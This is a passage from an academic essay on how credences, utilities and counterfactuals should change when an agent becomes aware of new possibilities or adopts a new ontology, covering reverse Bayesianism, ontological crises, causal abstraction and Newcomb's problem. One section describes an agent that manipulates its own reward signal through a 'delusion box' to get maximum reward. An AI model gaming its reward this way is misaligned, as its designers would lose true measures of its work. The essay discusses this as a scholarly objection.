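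where P⁺ is the agent's credence after its awareness has grown. A basic proposition contains no "not", "and" or "or". Without that restriction, the rule would also preserve the ratio of A to not-A, which would fix A's probability and often leave no room for anything new. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a similar rule in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). He thinks an agent should conserve its attitudes as far as it can, and that finding its categories too coarse gives it no reason to change its mind about them.

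Suppose an investor thinks that a start-up will either succeed, with probability 0.6, or stagnate, with probability 0.4. Shares would bring her 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it stagnates, and a bond would bring her 5 whatever happens. The shares have an expected value of 6, so she prefers them. She then realizes that a lawsuit might ruin the company and leave its shareholders liable, which would cost her 20. She gives this a probability of 0.2 and keeps the ratio of success to stagnation at 3 to 2, so their probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32. The expected value of the shares is now 0.48 × 10 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.2 × (−20) = 0.8, so she should buy the bond.

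The ratio rule did not supply the figure of 0.2. If n is the probability of a lawsuit, the shares are worth 6 − 26n, so she should still buy them if n is below about 3.8%. Because the rule does not determine n, an agent can follow it perfectly and still not know what to choose.

The rule also leaves open how the new probability depends on the option she takes. Suppose she is as likely to buy the shares as the bond. Her overall credence of 0.2 in a lawsuit could come from a credence of 0.4 if she buys the shares and 0 if she buys the bond, perhaps because her money would pay for the product that provokes the suit. The shares are then worth 0.36 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −4.4. It could also come from a credence of 0 if she buys the shares and 0.4 if she buys the bond, perhaps because the company would cut corners without her money. The shares are then worth 6, as they were at the start. In both cases,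 success remains one and a half times as likely as stagnation.

Causal and evidential theorists can also disagree about the new possibility as soon as she notices it. Suppose her money makes no difference to the company, but she tends to buy shares only in sound companies. Her credence in a lawsuit might again be zero given that she buys the shares and 0.4 given that she doesn't. EDT uses the credence given that she buys, so it values the shares at 6 and recommends them. CDT keeps the probability of a lawsuit at 0.2 whether or not she buys, so it values the shares at 0.8 and recommends the bond. This disagreement is inferred from the ratio rule, which is compatible with either theory.

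### New outcomes and new options

Karni and Vierø do not take the agent's states as given. They build each state as a function that assigns one consequence to every act. With two acts and two consequences, x and y, there are four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | x | x | y | y |
| Second act | x | y | x | y |

These states have the same form as Jeffrey's expanded states for the smoker. If every option has one determinate outcome and the agent's choice does not influence which state holds, the states can serve as dependency hypotheses. The construction therefore shows roughly how awareness growth affects the K's in Lewis's formula.

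If the agent discovers a third consequence, the number of states rises from four to nine. The four old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities, and the agent adds five new ones. If it discovers a third act instead, the number rises to eight, because each old state splits in two according to which consequence the new act would bring. A new act therefore makes every old dependency hypothesis incomplete, even if the agent has learned nothing about its old acts. Karni and Vierø give the example of option trading, which offered people new ways to reach the familiar consequences of gaining and losing money.

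Suppose State 2 had a probability of 0.3. After the discovery of the new act, its two successors share that 0.3, but the ratio rule does not say how. An added assumption, act independence, settles the matter. It requires that what one act would bring gives no information about what another would bring. If the new act has a 0.7 chance of bringing x, the successors get 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the same figure of 0.7 divides the other three states. (This is a different requirement from the independence of states from acts, which EDT and CDT interpret in their own ways.)

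Act independence is easy to use, but it is false whenever one hidden fact affects the outcomes of several options. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem gives the opaque box an even chance of being full and treats the outcomes of the two acts as independent. It then assigns probability 0.25 to a state that a causal agent should rule out, in which taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring only $1,000. Its initial values still match CDT's, $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, because an option's value depends only on the probabilities of its own consequences. But if the agent learns that taking one box would bring $1,000,000, it still gives taking both only an even chance of bringing $1,001,000. It therefore values taking both at $501,000 and takes one box. A sound causal agent would infer that the box is full and take both.

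### Counterexamples to the ratio rule

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani 2021) describes a case in which you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

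The propositions "the singer is the landlord" and "the singer is a tenant" are incompatible and had equal credences. They still cover every possibility, so under the ratio rule each stays at 0.5. But "the singer is the landlord" and "the singer is Bob" were also incompatible and had equal credences, so "the singer is Bob" must stay at 0.5 too. That equals the whole probability that the singer is a tenant, so under the rule you must give no credence to the new possibility that the singer is the other tenant.

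It seems more reasonable to keep the credences in the landlord and Bob equal and let the credence in a tenant rise. If each possible singer gets a credence of one third, for instance, the value of a bet that pays £10 if the singer is a tenant rises from £5 to about £6.67.

Mahtani then gives a second case with the same structure. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side of these coins always shows a lion. You give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Tails should stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose probability. If you kept heads and the lion equal, as you kept the landlord and Bob equal, you would have to conclude that a fair coin is more likely to land tails.

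In an earlier draft, Steele and Stefánsson limited the ratio rule to pairs of propositions for which the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant. Mahtani shows that this version gives the right answer in the tenant case but the wrong one in the coin case. Your initial credences follow the same pattern in both cases, so she concludes that something besides those credences must determine how they should change. She suggests that people have dispositional attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised by a second tenant, while a close friend who knew the flat well would be astonished, though neither had considered the possibility before.

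If Mahtani is right, an agent might also have dispositions about what its options would lead to in a case it has never considered. She does not extend her account to counterfactuals, and she says she gives only a rough indication of how these attitudes should guide the change in credence.

Steele and Stefánsson's counterexample for refinement uses the cinema. Once you realise that a film's language can be hard or easy, you recall that the owner is simple-minded and conclude that tonight's film is probably easy. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you initially considered a thriller and a comedy equally likely. You now assign probability 0.8 to easy language, 0.7 to a thriller if the language is easy and 0.3 to a thriller if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2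 × 0.3 = 0.62. If a thriller is worth 10 to you, a comedy 0 and an evening at home 5.5, you now go out, although you would have stayed at home before.

A defender of the ratio rule could say that you knew about the owner all along and have only corrected some sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of what the inference needed but lacked the new distinction. A defender could also split the change into two steps, in which awareness first grows with the ratios fixed and an ordinary revision follows. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be an odd kind of learning, because nothing would prompt it. Their replies are convincing in the cinema example, because a person who had never connected language with difficulty had no reason to connect the owner's taste with the genre.

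### Has the agent replaced its possibilities or divided them?

Steele and Stefánsson trace these failures to the structure of awareness growth. In their model, an agent's possibilities are the consistent ways of assigning true or false to the basic propositions it is aware of. When the agent becomes aware of a new basic proposition, each of its new possibilities assigns one more truth value than the old ones did. "Thriller" therefore corresponds to a different set of possibilities than before. They conclude that there is no clear line between the credences that the growth affects and those it doesn't, so an instruction to change only the affected ones doesn't specify which credences to change.

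They consider a weaker rule, under which an agent's new credences, conditional on the possibilities it used to recognise, should equal its old credences. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the rule would forbid any change in the old credences, and the cinema example refutes it. They leave open whether the rule holds for expansions.

De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* sets out the opposing view, that the space of possibilities stays fixed and the agent learns to divide it more finely. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories, but if she doesn't think that novels and poems exhaust the possibilities, she must also have some credence that the book is something else. When she learns of short stories, she divides "something else" into "short stories" and "something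 else still". On this view, every expansion is a refinement of a catch-all proposition such as "something else".

Many philosophers object that nobody could assign a sensible probability to a catch-all possibility, "everything else", without being able to specify what it contains. De Canson replies that people can know a lot about it. If someone who loves experimental literature gives a book as a present, it is probably something less ordinary than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories were abandoned has reason to expect that the true one is still missing from her list. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may assign a probability to the catch-all, but deny that rationality requires it. They also doubt that the agent can define "everything else" without access to a complete set of possibilities.

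De Canson's argument is persuasive for agents that suspect their list of possibilities is incomplete, but it does not help with an agent that is certain every book is a novel or a collection of poems. De Canson treats that case as part of the older problem of logical omniscience, in which standard Bayesianism requires agents to recognise every necessary truth.

Neither side applies its view to causal or evidential decision theory, but some consequences seem to follow. Suppose that before the investor thought of lawsuits, she had given a probability of 0.2 to the catch-all "something else". To compare the shares with the bond, she would have needed the average value of the shares if the catch-all were true. She should have bought the shares if that average was above 1 and the bond if it was below 1. An evidential agent therefore needs a probability for the catch-all given each option, and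 a value for each option if the catch-all is true.

The catch-all is too coarse to be a dependency hypothesis because it doesn't specify how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts. A causal agent that includes it in Lewis's formula will therefore reason evidentially within it. The part of the model that the agent knows least about could then contain a hidden Newcomb-style correlation.

On the replacement view, the agent cannot assume that its old credences in dependency hypotheses or its old probabilities of outcomes given acts carry over. It may have good reason to keep most of them, but it has to judge that case by case.

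### Which arguments for conditionalization carry over

Pettigrew approaches the question through six arguments for conditionalization. They form three pairs, each with one argument about practical utility and one about the accuracy of beliefs. All six support the same rule for learning evidence, but their conclusions differ when he applies them to awareness growth.

| Basis of the argument | Result for refinement | Result for expansion |
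|---|---|---|
| Adopt the plan for changing credences that has the highest expected utility | No constraint | No constraint |
| Avoid plans that guarantee a loss of money or accuracy | Old credences must be an average of the possible new ones | The same |
| Adopt the new credences that the old ones expect to do best | Keep the old credences | No constraint |

Arguments based on the best plan fail when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, because the agent must work out what the plan would have it believe in each possible world. It can do this when it expects evidence, since each world determines what it will learn, but its worlds do not determine which new concepts it will acquire, because describing those concepts would require already having them.

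The averaging requirement is too weak to be much use. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to lower your probability that Jan is on the left to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of conservative. You have no reason for either change, but the new probabilities average to 1/2, so the plan meets the requirement.

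The last pair of arguments gives a result for refinement that Pettigrew thinks is too strict. Suppose you assign a credence of a third to each of three possibilities, that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, only because you know nothing that favours one over another. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You may reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which raises your credence that she is a liberal from a third to a half. Pettigrew's explanation is that old credences guide an agent only while it still sees the world through them. It tends to abandon them when it realises that it would have started with different ones had it known of the new possibility. The effect is usually local, so learning of a new category of liberal need not change your estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

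In an expansion, Pettigrew does find that your old credences have to change, though his argument doesn't determine by how much. Suppose you gave a credence of a third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then realise she might be a leftist. If you keep those credences, you would pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. You would lose £3 if she is a leftist and break even otherwise, with no chance of a gain.

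Pettigrew's conclusions about credences in general extend to the credences that counterfactuals depend on. A causal agent's confidence in a dependency hypothesis is an ordinary credence, and an evidential agent's act-conditional probabilities are ratios of ordinary credences. If awareness growth can remove the authority of an agent's other opinions, it can also remove the authority of these credences and conditional probabilities.

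### Revising utilities as well as probabilities

An agent that thinks of new outcomes may also have to revise what it wants. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends Savage's theory to agents whose states and outcomes both change. He derives three rules from six axioms. The agent rescales the probabilities of preserved events proportionally, much as reverse Bayesianism requires. It may change the utilities of preserved outcomes only by multiplying them all by one positive number and adding one constant. Enough probabilities never change, because they represent objective risks such as coin tosses.

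The utility rule preserves comparisons among old outcomes. If the investor rescales her utilities from 10, 5 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1, the outcome she first valued at 5 is still exactly as good as an even chance of the outcomes she first valued at 10 and 0. She must also place the loss from a lawsuit on the new scale, and the rule does not determine where. The rule also does not apply to outcomes that split. When "a million in notes" divides into genuine and counterfeit notes, the agent has not preserved the old outcome, so it may assign new values to both new ones.

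Dietrich's rules allow credences to depend on how the agent describes an event. In his example, someone who regards war between two countries as a single scenario thinks it is likely. When he divides it into an attack by the first country and an attack by the second, he finds each implausible and concludes that war is unlikely. He might buy insurance against war under the first description and refuse it under the second, so his verdict fails the stability test even though he has obeyed the rules. Dietrich also formulates stricter conditions that would prevent this by requiring the agent to judge coarse events and outcomes by the finer ones they contain, but he doubts that an agent could use distinctions it has not yet drawn.

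An agent may also lack the concepts to represent a new option. If its model does not distinguish possibilities by how a coin lands, it cannot represent a bet on the coin, and any counterfactual about the bet fails the possibility test. Dietrich suggests that agents may form concepts as their options require them, in which case the offer of the bet would prompt the agent to think about the coin. But his formula, like Savage's, gives each state the same probability whichever act the agent takes, so it presupposes an answer to how the new states depend on the options.

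### Choosing in the expectation of surprises

An agent can know that its awareness will grow without knowing how. Pettigrew points out that the agent cannot examine a specific new possibility in advance, because it would then already be aware of that possibility. But it may be able to estimate how often surprises occur. Steele and Stefánsson describe a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who base the probability of a catch-all for unforeseen possibilities on the agent's past experience of limited awareness.

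Suppose that before the investor thinks of lawsuits, she reviews 50 of her earlier share purchases. In 10 of them, something she had never considered decided the result, and her average return in those cases was −4. This never happened with her bonds. She can then value the shares at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4 and choose the bond, even though she can't say what might go wrong.

An evidential agent can use that record directly, since it shows how often surprises followed share purchases. A causal agent has to ask why the surprises occurred. If she usually bought shares in turbulent years, and the turbulence caused the surprises, she should use her credence that this year is turbulent, without raising it on the supposition that she buys.

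A record of this kind is less useful for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which can change what a person values and teach her things she could not have grasped beforehand. Mahtani acknowledges that her account may not cover them, since a person may have no disposition towards something she has no concept of. Dietrich's utility rule doesn't help either, because it constrains only the outcomes the person could already conceive of. She could commit in advance to a rule for handling whatever she discovers, but she would have to state it using concepts she already has.

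## Carrying counterfactuals from an old model to a new one

An agent that replaces its ontology can lose the concepts it used to state its goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can no longer tell which states meet its goal. People can go through something similar. An entry on the online forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses her faith in God, and with it the view of life that made sense of her goals.

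The same problem affects the agent's counterfactuals. "If I opened this valve, the atoms would slow down" describes a result that the new model may be unable to express. Rules for awareness growth such as reverse Bayesianism don't help, because they preserve the ratios between the probabilities of old propositions, and the new model may not contain those propositions. The agent needs a way to translate its old counterfactuals into the new model's terms.

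### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc works with finite-state models. At each time step the agent acts, the world enters a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The next state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the current state. Such a model consists of one transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and one sensor matrix A. Each column of Tˣ stands for a current state and gives the probability of each next state if the agent does x, so the transition matrices are tables of counterfactuals.

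Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state s by averaging its old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

where the sum runs over the old states r. To find φ, he adds a reverse map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. He then searches for the pair of maps with which each model best simulates the other:

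1. Translate a new state into the old model, perform x there, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same probabilities as performing x in the new model, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action.
2. The same should hold in the other direction, so φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
3. The models should also agree about sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

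He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adds up the results. A hill-climbing program starts from random maps and makes small improvements until it finds no more. The maps are meant to translate utilities, but the program compares the models action by action, so the remaining mismatch also measures how far the models' counterfactuals disagree.

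### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of the program gave this translation:

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Translated utility |
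|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The goal stays at the right end, as most people would expect. The split in the middle would matter if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old third cell. The agent would then value the new fourth cell at 1 and the new third cell at about ½.

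The counterfactuals don't carry over as well. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the five cells and moves right. In the new model, it is certain to reach cell 4. To predict the same move through the old model, the agent first translates its position into old cell 2 or old cell 3. One step then takes it to old cell 3 or to the right end. Translating back with de Blanc's reverse map gives probabilities of 0.14 for new cell 3, 0.36 for cell 4 and 0.50 for cell 5. Suppose each step reduces utility by 0.3 and reaching the goal in cell 5 adds 1. An agent with time for only one step would move right because the translated prediction gives it a 0.50 chance of reaching the goal, but it would end up in cell 4 and lose 0.3. The agent should use φ to value the new states, but take its counterfactuals from the new model.

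A better search could not remove this mismatch. An agent that starts at the left end and takes three steps right reaches the right end in the old model but stops one cell short in the new one. The sensors give different readings in those two cells, so no map that preserves sensor readings can make the results match. The agent has learned that one of its old counterfactuals was false, and a good translation should not preserve it.

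The method also assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, since de Blanc treats them as fixed features of its body. The corridor example depends on this assumption because the corridor's two halves are mirror images. If the two movements and the two end readings could swap roles, a map that reversed the corridor would fit just as well but send the agent to the wrong end. Even with fixed actions and sensors, the program found several local optima, and rival maps might lead to different choices in a harder case. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

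### Intervening before or after translating

The four-cell model was wrong about the corridor. Often an old model is merely coarse, and the agent would like to know whether its counterfactuals are still reliable now that it has a more detailed one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, propose a condition for this. Let τ be a map from detailed states to coarse states, and let ω be a map from interventions in the detailed model to interventions in the coarse one. For every intervention i that the detailed model allows, the condition is

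τ(P_detailed after i) = P_coarse after ω(i)

Suppose someone heats a container of gas. One can change the motions of the particles in the detailed model, work out what they do, and then calculate the temperature and pressure. Or one can translate "heat the gas" into the coarse model and read off the temperature and pressure. The coarse model is reliable about heating if both methods give the same probabilities. Rubenstein and colleagues hold that a claim like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if the coarse model passes this test.

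Whether it passes depends on which options the agent has. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond the same way to two advertisements. The coarse model includes only the advertisements, the number of votes from each group, and the winner. If a campaign manager is choosing which advertisements to air, the two routes agree and she loses nothing by leaving individual voters out of the model. If she could also fix the vote of voter 3, the coarse model would have no clear equivalent of that act, so the counterfactual about it would fail the possibility test.

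Beckers and Halpern also show that the condition is too easy to satisfy when a model allows few interventions. Two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other if the only intervention either allows is leaving things alone and each has only one outcome with positive probability. A coarse model can therefore match everything that happens without being any use for predicting what would happen if something were changed. Their stricter definition requires every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state, derives the map between interventions from the map between states, and requires the models to agree whatever the probabilities of the background conditions.

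They expect the most useful abstractions to be those in which each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables, as the vote totals do. But *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that meet a strong version of their definition without this grouping. So an old variable can remain usable even if the agent cannot identify a separate set of new variables that make it up.

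Exact agreement is a demanding requirement for models used in practice. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) develops an approximate version of the condition. An agent that relies on approximation still has to check that the errors are too small to change which option comes out best. In the corridor example, the errors were large enough to change the best option.

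### What happens if you set total cholesterol?

Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. They assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it and got conflicting results. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which protects against it, so two diets with the same effect on the total can have opposite effects on the heart.

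Spirtes and Scheines (2003), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the case to define a general problem. A manipulation of a variable is ambiguous if setting that variable leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causal work. Their figures are hypothetical:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
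| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The counterfactual "If I set total cholesterol to medium, my risk would be x" has no single correct value of x. The risk is 0.1 if HDL is high and 0.8 if LDL is high, but the coarse model represents both detailed interventions as setting total cholesterol to medium. It can assign only one distribution to that intervention, so it cannot match both risks.

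Suppose a patient has high levels of both LDL and HDL cholesterol and can take a drug that brings her total down to medium. She values heart disease at −10 and the nuisance of the drug at −1. Refusing the drug is worth 0.3 × (−10) = −3. If it lowers LDL, taking it is worth −1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −2. If it lowers HDL, taking it is worth −1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −9. Before she learned of the two kinds, she might have read about a trial of a different drug, one that lowers LDL, concluded that medium cholesterol means a risk of 0.1, and taken any drug that lowered the total. Her old counterfactual passed the determinacy test, because her model gave one definite answer, but it fails the stability test once she splits total cholesterol into LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines warn that a randomised trial will produce this kind of misleading answer, because nothing in the trial shows that the result depended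 on how the researchers changed the total.

An evidential agent can calculate conditional probabilities even for coarse variables, but these don't show what the drug does. In the table, 44% of people have medium cholesterol, and 26.8% have both medium cholesterol and heart disease, so the probability of disease given a medium total is 0.268 / 0.44, or about 0.61. This figure reflects how people in the population come to have a medium total, usually by having high LDL. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) warns against treating an intervention on a total in this way, as if one were waiting for its parts to take suitable values by themselves. Even if the parts had no effect on the outcome, a common cause of the parts and the outcome could make the total look effective.

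An evidential theorist can correctly reply that the patient should condition on taking this particular drug, not merely on having medium total cholesterol. But the patient is then in the same position as a causal agent, because she needs to know how people fare after taking this drug and can't learn that from her data on total cholesterol.

A counterfactual can still have a single answer after a coarse variable is split. In a second set of figures from Spirtes and Scheines, the risk of heart disease is 0.1 when HDL and LDL are both low, 0.3 when exactly one is high, and 0.8 when both are high. Setting total cholesterol to medium then gives a risk of 0.3 whichever kind is high, so the old counterfactual about heart disease still has a single answer. The risk of another disease depends only on HDL, and is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, so setting the total to medium does not give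 a single risk for that disease. An agent therefore has to check, for each outcome it cares about, whether setting the coarse variable still gives a single answer.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) reverses the procedure and builds coarse variables by grouping detailed states that have the same effects. This method would merge the two ways of having a medium total in the second set of figures, but it would merge nothing in the first set because all four combinations have different risks.

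Coarse variables can even make the direction of causation unclear. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with four quantities, where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Let X be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y the average of Y₁ and Y₂. An agent that can move only X₁ and Y₁ will find that changing X changes Y but not the reverse, while one that can move only X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. "If I raised X, Y would change" is therefore true for the first agent and false for the second, even in the same world, because they raise X in different ways.

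### Goals about percepts

An agent could avoid translating its goals by caring only about its percepts, the readings from its sensors. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises a reward signal of this kind. De Blanc grants that this avoids the crisis, because the possible sequences of percepts stay the same when the rest of the ontology changes. He objects that designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

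In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) reviews an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about an agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that can alter its observations. With the box, the agent can receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it would earn 0.8 on average without using the box. If p is its confidence that the box exists, using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). The agent is sure to prefer the box once p exceeds about 83%, and it can raise p by exploring. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof.

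Percept-based goals also don't help an agent predict the results of its actions, though they give it a stable way to value them. A patient who cared only about her future sensations would still need to know which sensations the drug would cause, and that depends on whether it lowers LDL or HDL.

Hibbard prefers to state the goal as a description that the agent matches to something in the model it learns. For example, the goal might be that a certain John Smith is healthy, described in enough detail for the agent to recognise both the man and his health. Hibbard shows in a simple example that such an agent avoids the delusion box, because false observations would make its estimates of the real situation less accurate. But the description may match nothing in the learned model. The agent then fails or keeps looking for a match, and it is back in an ontological crisis.

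### Fuller instructions and ranges of answers

The patient could instead replace "lower my total cholesterol" with an option that specifies what happens to each kind, such as "lower LDL and leave HDL alone", which has a single result in the detailed model. *Lost in Aggregation* treats a rule for how the parts change as necessary for any intervention on an aggregate. Specifying the parts is the best remedy where it is available, but the patient can do so only after she discovers the two kinds of cholesterol, and the counterfactual misled her before that. LDL might also turn out to have components with different effects, in which case she would have to revise the option again.

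She can protect herself to some extent by describing her options as things she can do directly, such as swallowing a certain pill. This is roughly what de Blanc does when he keeps the actions fixed. She can still swallow the pill under the new model, and she has only ordinary uncertainty about its effects. A causal agent can treat "the pill lowers LDL" and "the pill lowers HDL" as dependency hypotheses. If r is her credence that it lowers LDL, taking it is worth −9 + 7r, so she should take it only if r is above 6/7, or about 86%. The drawback is that her old evidence about total cholesterol no longer applies directly to any of her options, and she can't get r from the old model or the table.

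Spirtes and Scheines consider leaving the answer open. They think that without further information, the most informative honest answer is the whole set of possible effects, here a risk of 0.1 or 0.8. That would be enough to decide if refusing the drug were worth −10 instead of −3. The patient should then take it whichever kind it lowers, since taking it is worth at least −9. With the original numbers, taking the drug is worth −2 or −9 and refusing it is worth −3, so the range doesn't settle the choice. She needs either a probability or a rule for choosing without one, such as avoiding the worst possible result.

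Replacing the range with an average taken from data is risky because the average can lie outside the range. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that an aggregated treatment can have a negative estimated effect even if every version of it has a positive effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of tutoring raises a pupil's score by 5 points an hour and another kind by 1 point an hour. If the pupils with one hour all had the first kind and the pupils with two hours all had the second, the gain would fall from 5 points for one hour to 2 points for two. A parent who used those data to answer "what if my child had more tutoring?" would expect a lower score and cancel lessons that help.

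### Variables that survive a change of ontology

De Blanc's search begins once the agent has both models. It would be more useful to know in advance which of the agent's current concepts any reasonable successor model will be able to express. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind about latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but the agent does not observe directly.

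Two hypothetical agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Here, Alice can stand for the old model and Bob for the new one. Each agent's latent must satisfy a mediation condition, which requires the two observables to be probabilistically independent given the latent, so that the latent accounts for everything they have in common. Alice's latent is a natural latent if it also satisfies a redundancy condition, which requires that its value can be worked out from either observable alone.

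If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever latent Bob uses. What both observables reveal about Alice's latent is information they share, and Bob's latent accounts for all shared information, so it must contain the value of hers. The converse also holds because Bob could use either observable as his latent. To guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable must determine her latent by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

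Temperature is their main example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk has nearly the same measured temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent given that temperature. This offers some hope for the agent whose goal concerned a region's temperature. A quantum model may lack the atoms in the agent's old model, but if it makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas and explains what they have in common, the agent can recover the temperature from it. The conditions need only hold approximately. In another example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each. The medians nearly always agree, and the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

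Wentworth and Lorell state most of the guarantee's limits themselves. A natural latent does not always exist, and the guarantee requires the two models to agree about the observables. The corridor models do not agree, since they predict different readings after three steps. Sam Eisenstat's theory of concept formation, *Condensation*, has similar aims. An introduction to it, also called *Condensation*, compares it with Wentworth's work.

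Neither condition in the theorem involves interventions, so a concept can translate perfectly and still leave a counterfactual ambiguous. Someone could raise the temperature of a container of gas by ten degrees by heating its left side or its right side. The whole container can end at the same temperature either way, but before the gas settles, the two methods affect a heat-sensitive sample at the left end differently. During that time, the two sides give different readings, and the gas has no single temperature to recover from either side. "If I raised the temperature by ten degrees, the sample would spoil" may therefore be true for one way of heating and false for the other, as with the two ways of lowering total cholesterol.

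## Newcomb-style problems under different causal models

Two agents can agree on every variable in Newcomb's problem and on the predictor's record, but still give different answers to "what would happen if I took one box?" because they disagree about what causes the choice. Causal graphs make this disagreement explicit by showing each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

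### Three graphs for one story

Four variables are enough to model Newcomb's problem: the agent's disposition to take one box or two, the prediction, the act and the payout. The disposition influences the prediction, and the prediction and the act determine the payout. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the predictor makes her prediction before the agent acts. The three graphs below share these features but differ in how they represent the agent's choice.

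In the intervention graph, either the disposition or a separate variable can cause the act. The separate variable lets the agent set the act directly and is independent of the disposition and the prediction. The predictor's 99% record comes from people who acted on their dispositions, so it isn't evidence of how well she predicts an agent that overrides its own. The agent's credence q that the opaque box is full is the same whichever act the agent supposes, so CDT's earlier calculation applies.

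In the policy graph, the agent sets its disposition, meaning the policy it will follow at the boxes. This policy affects both the prediction and the act. If the agent sets its policy to one-boxing, it will take one box, and the predictor will have foreseen this with probability 0.99.

In the ordinary-event graph, the agent's disposition is the only cause of the act and fully determines it. Wolfgang Schwarz describes this version in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. The predictor still errs occasionally because she sees only imperfect signs of the disposition. Nothing in the graph can set the act independently, so the model rules out the intervention in "if I intervened to take one box", and the counterfactual fails the possibility test. The agent can still treat the act as evidence and condition on it.

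| Graph | What the agent supposes | One box | Both boxes | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | It sets the act directly | q × 1,000,000 | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | Take both |
| Policy | It sets the policy behind the act and the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 | Take one |
| Ordinary event | It learns that it performs the act | 990,000 | 11,000 | Take one |

What an agent should do depends on more than its causal graph. An agent that accepts the policy graph should take both boxes if it sets only the act and leaves the policy unchanged. An agent that accepts the ordinary-event graph can still use Lewis's formula with the cells "full" and "empty", in which case it will also take both boxes. Causal theorists, who already distinguish cultivating a disposition from choosing at the boxes, will accept the policy graph only for an agent that the predictor has not yet examined.

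### Is a choice an intervention?

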